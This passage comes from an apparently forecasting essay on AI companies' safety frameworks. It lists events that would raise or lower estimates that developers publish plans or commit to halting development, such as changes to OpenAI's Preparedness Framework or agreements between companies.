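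- **A public framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or another leading Chinese developer.** This would raise the estimates for most developers and for all three leading companies, especially if the Chinese government then required others to do the same.
- **OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework.** If it keeps a clear duty to halt development at the Critical threshold, the estimate for promises to halt should rise a little. If it drops that duty, the estimate should fall towards 5%.
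- **A penalty for breaking a published framework.** Companies would probably continue to publish because the law requires it, but some would remove specific actions. The estimates for plans that name actions would therefore fall more than those for plans of any kind.
- **A verified agreement between companies or governments.** This would do the most for promises to halt, because no company would have to stop alone.

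Better forecasts may also be available long before 2035. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters estimated a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030.
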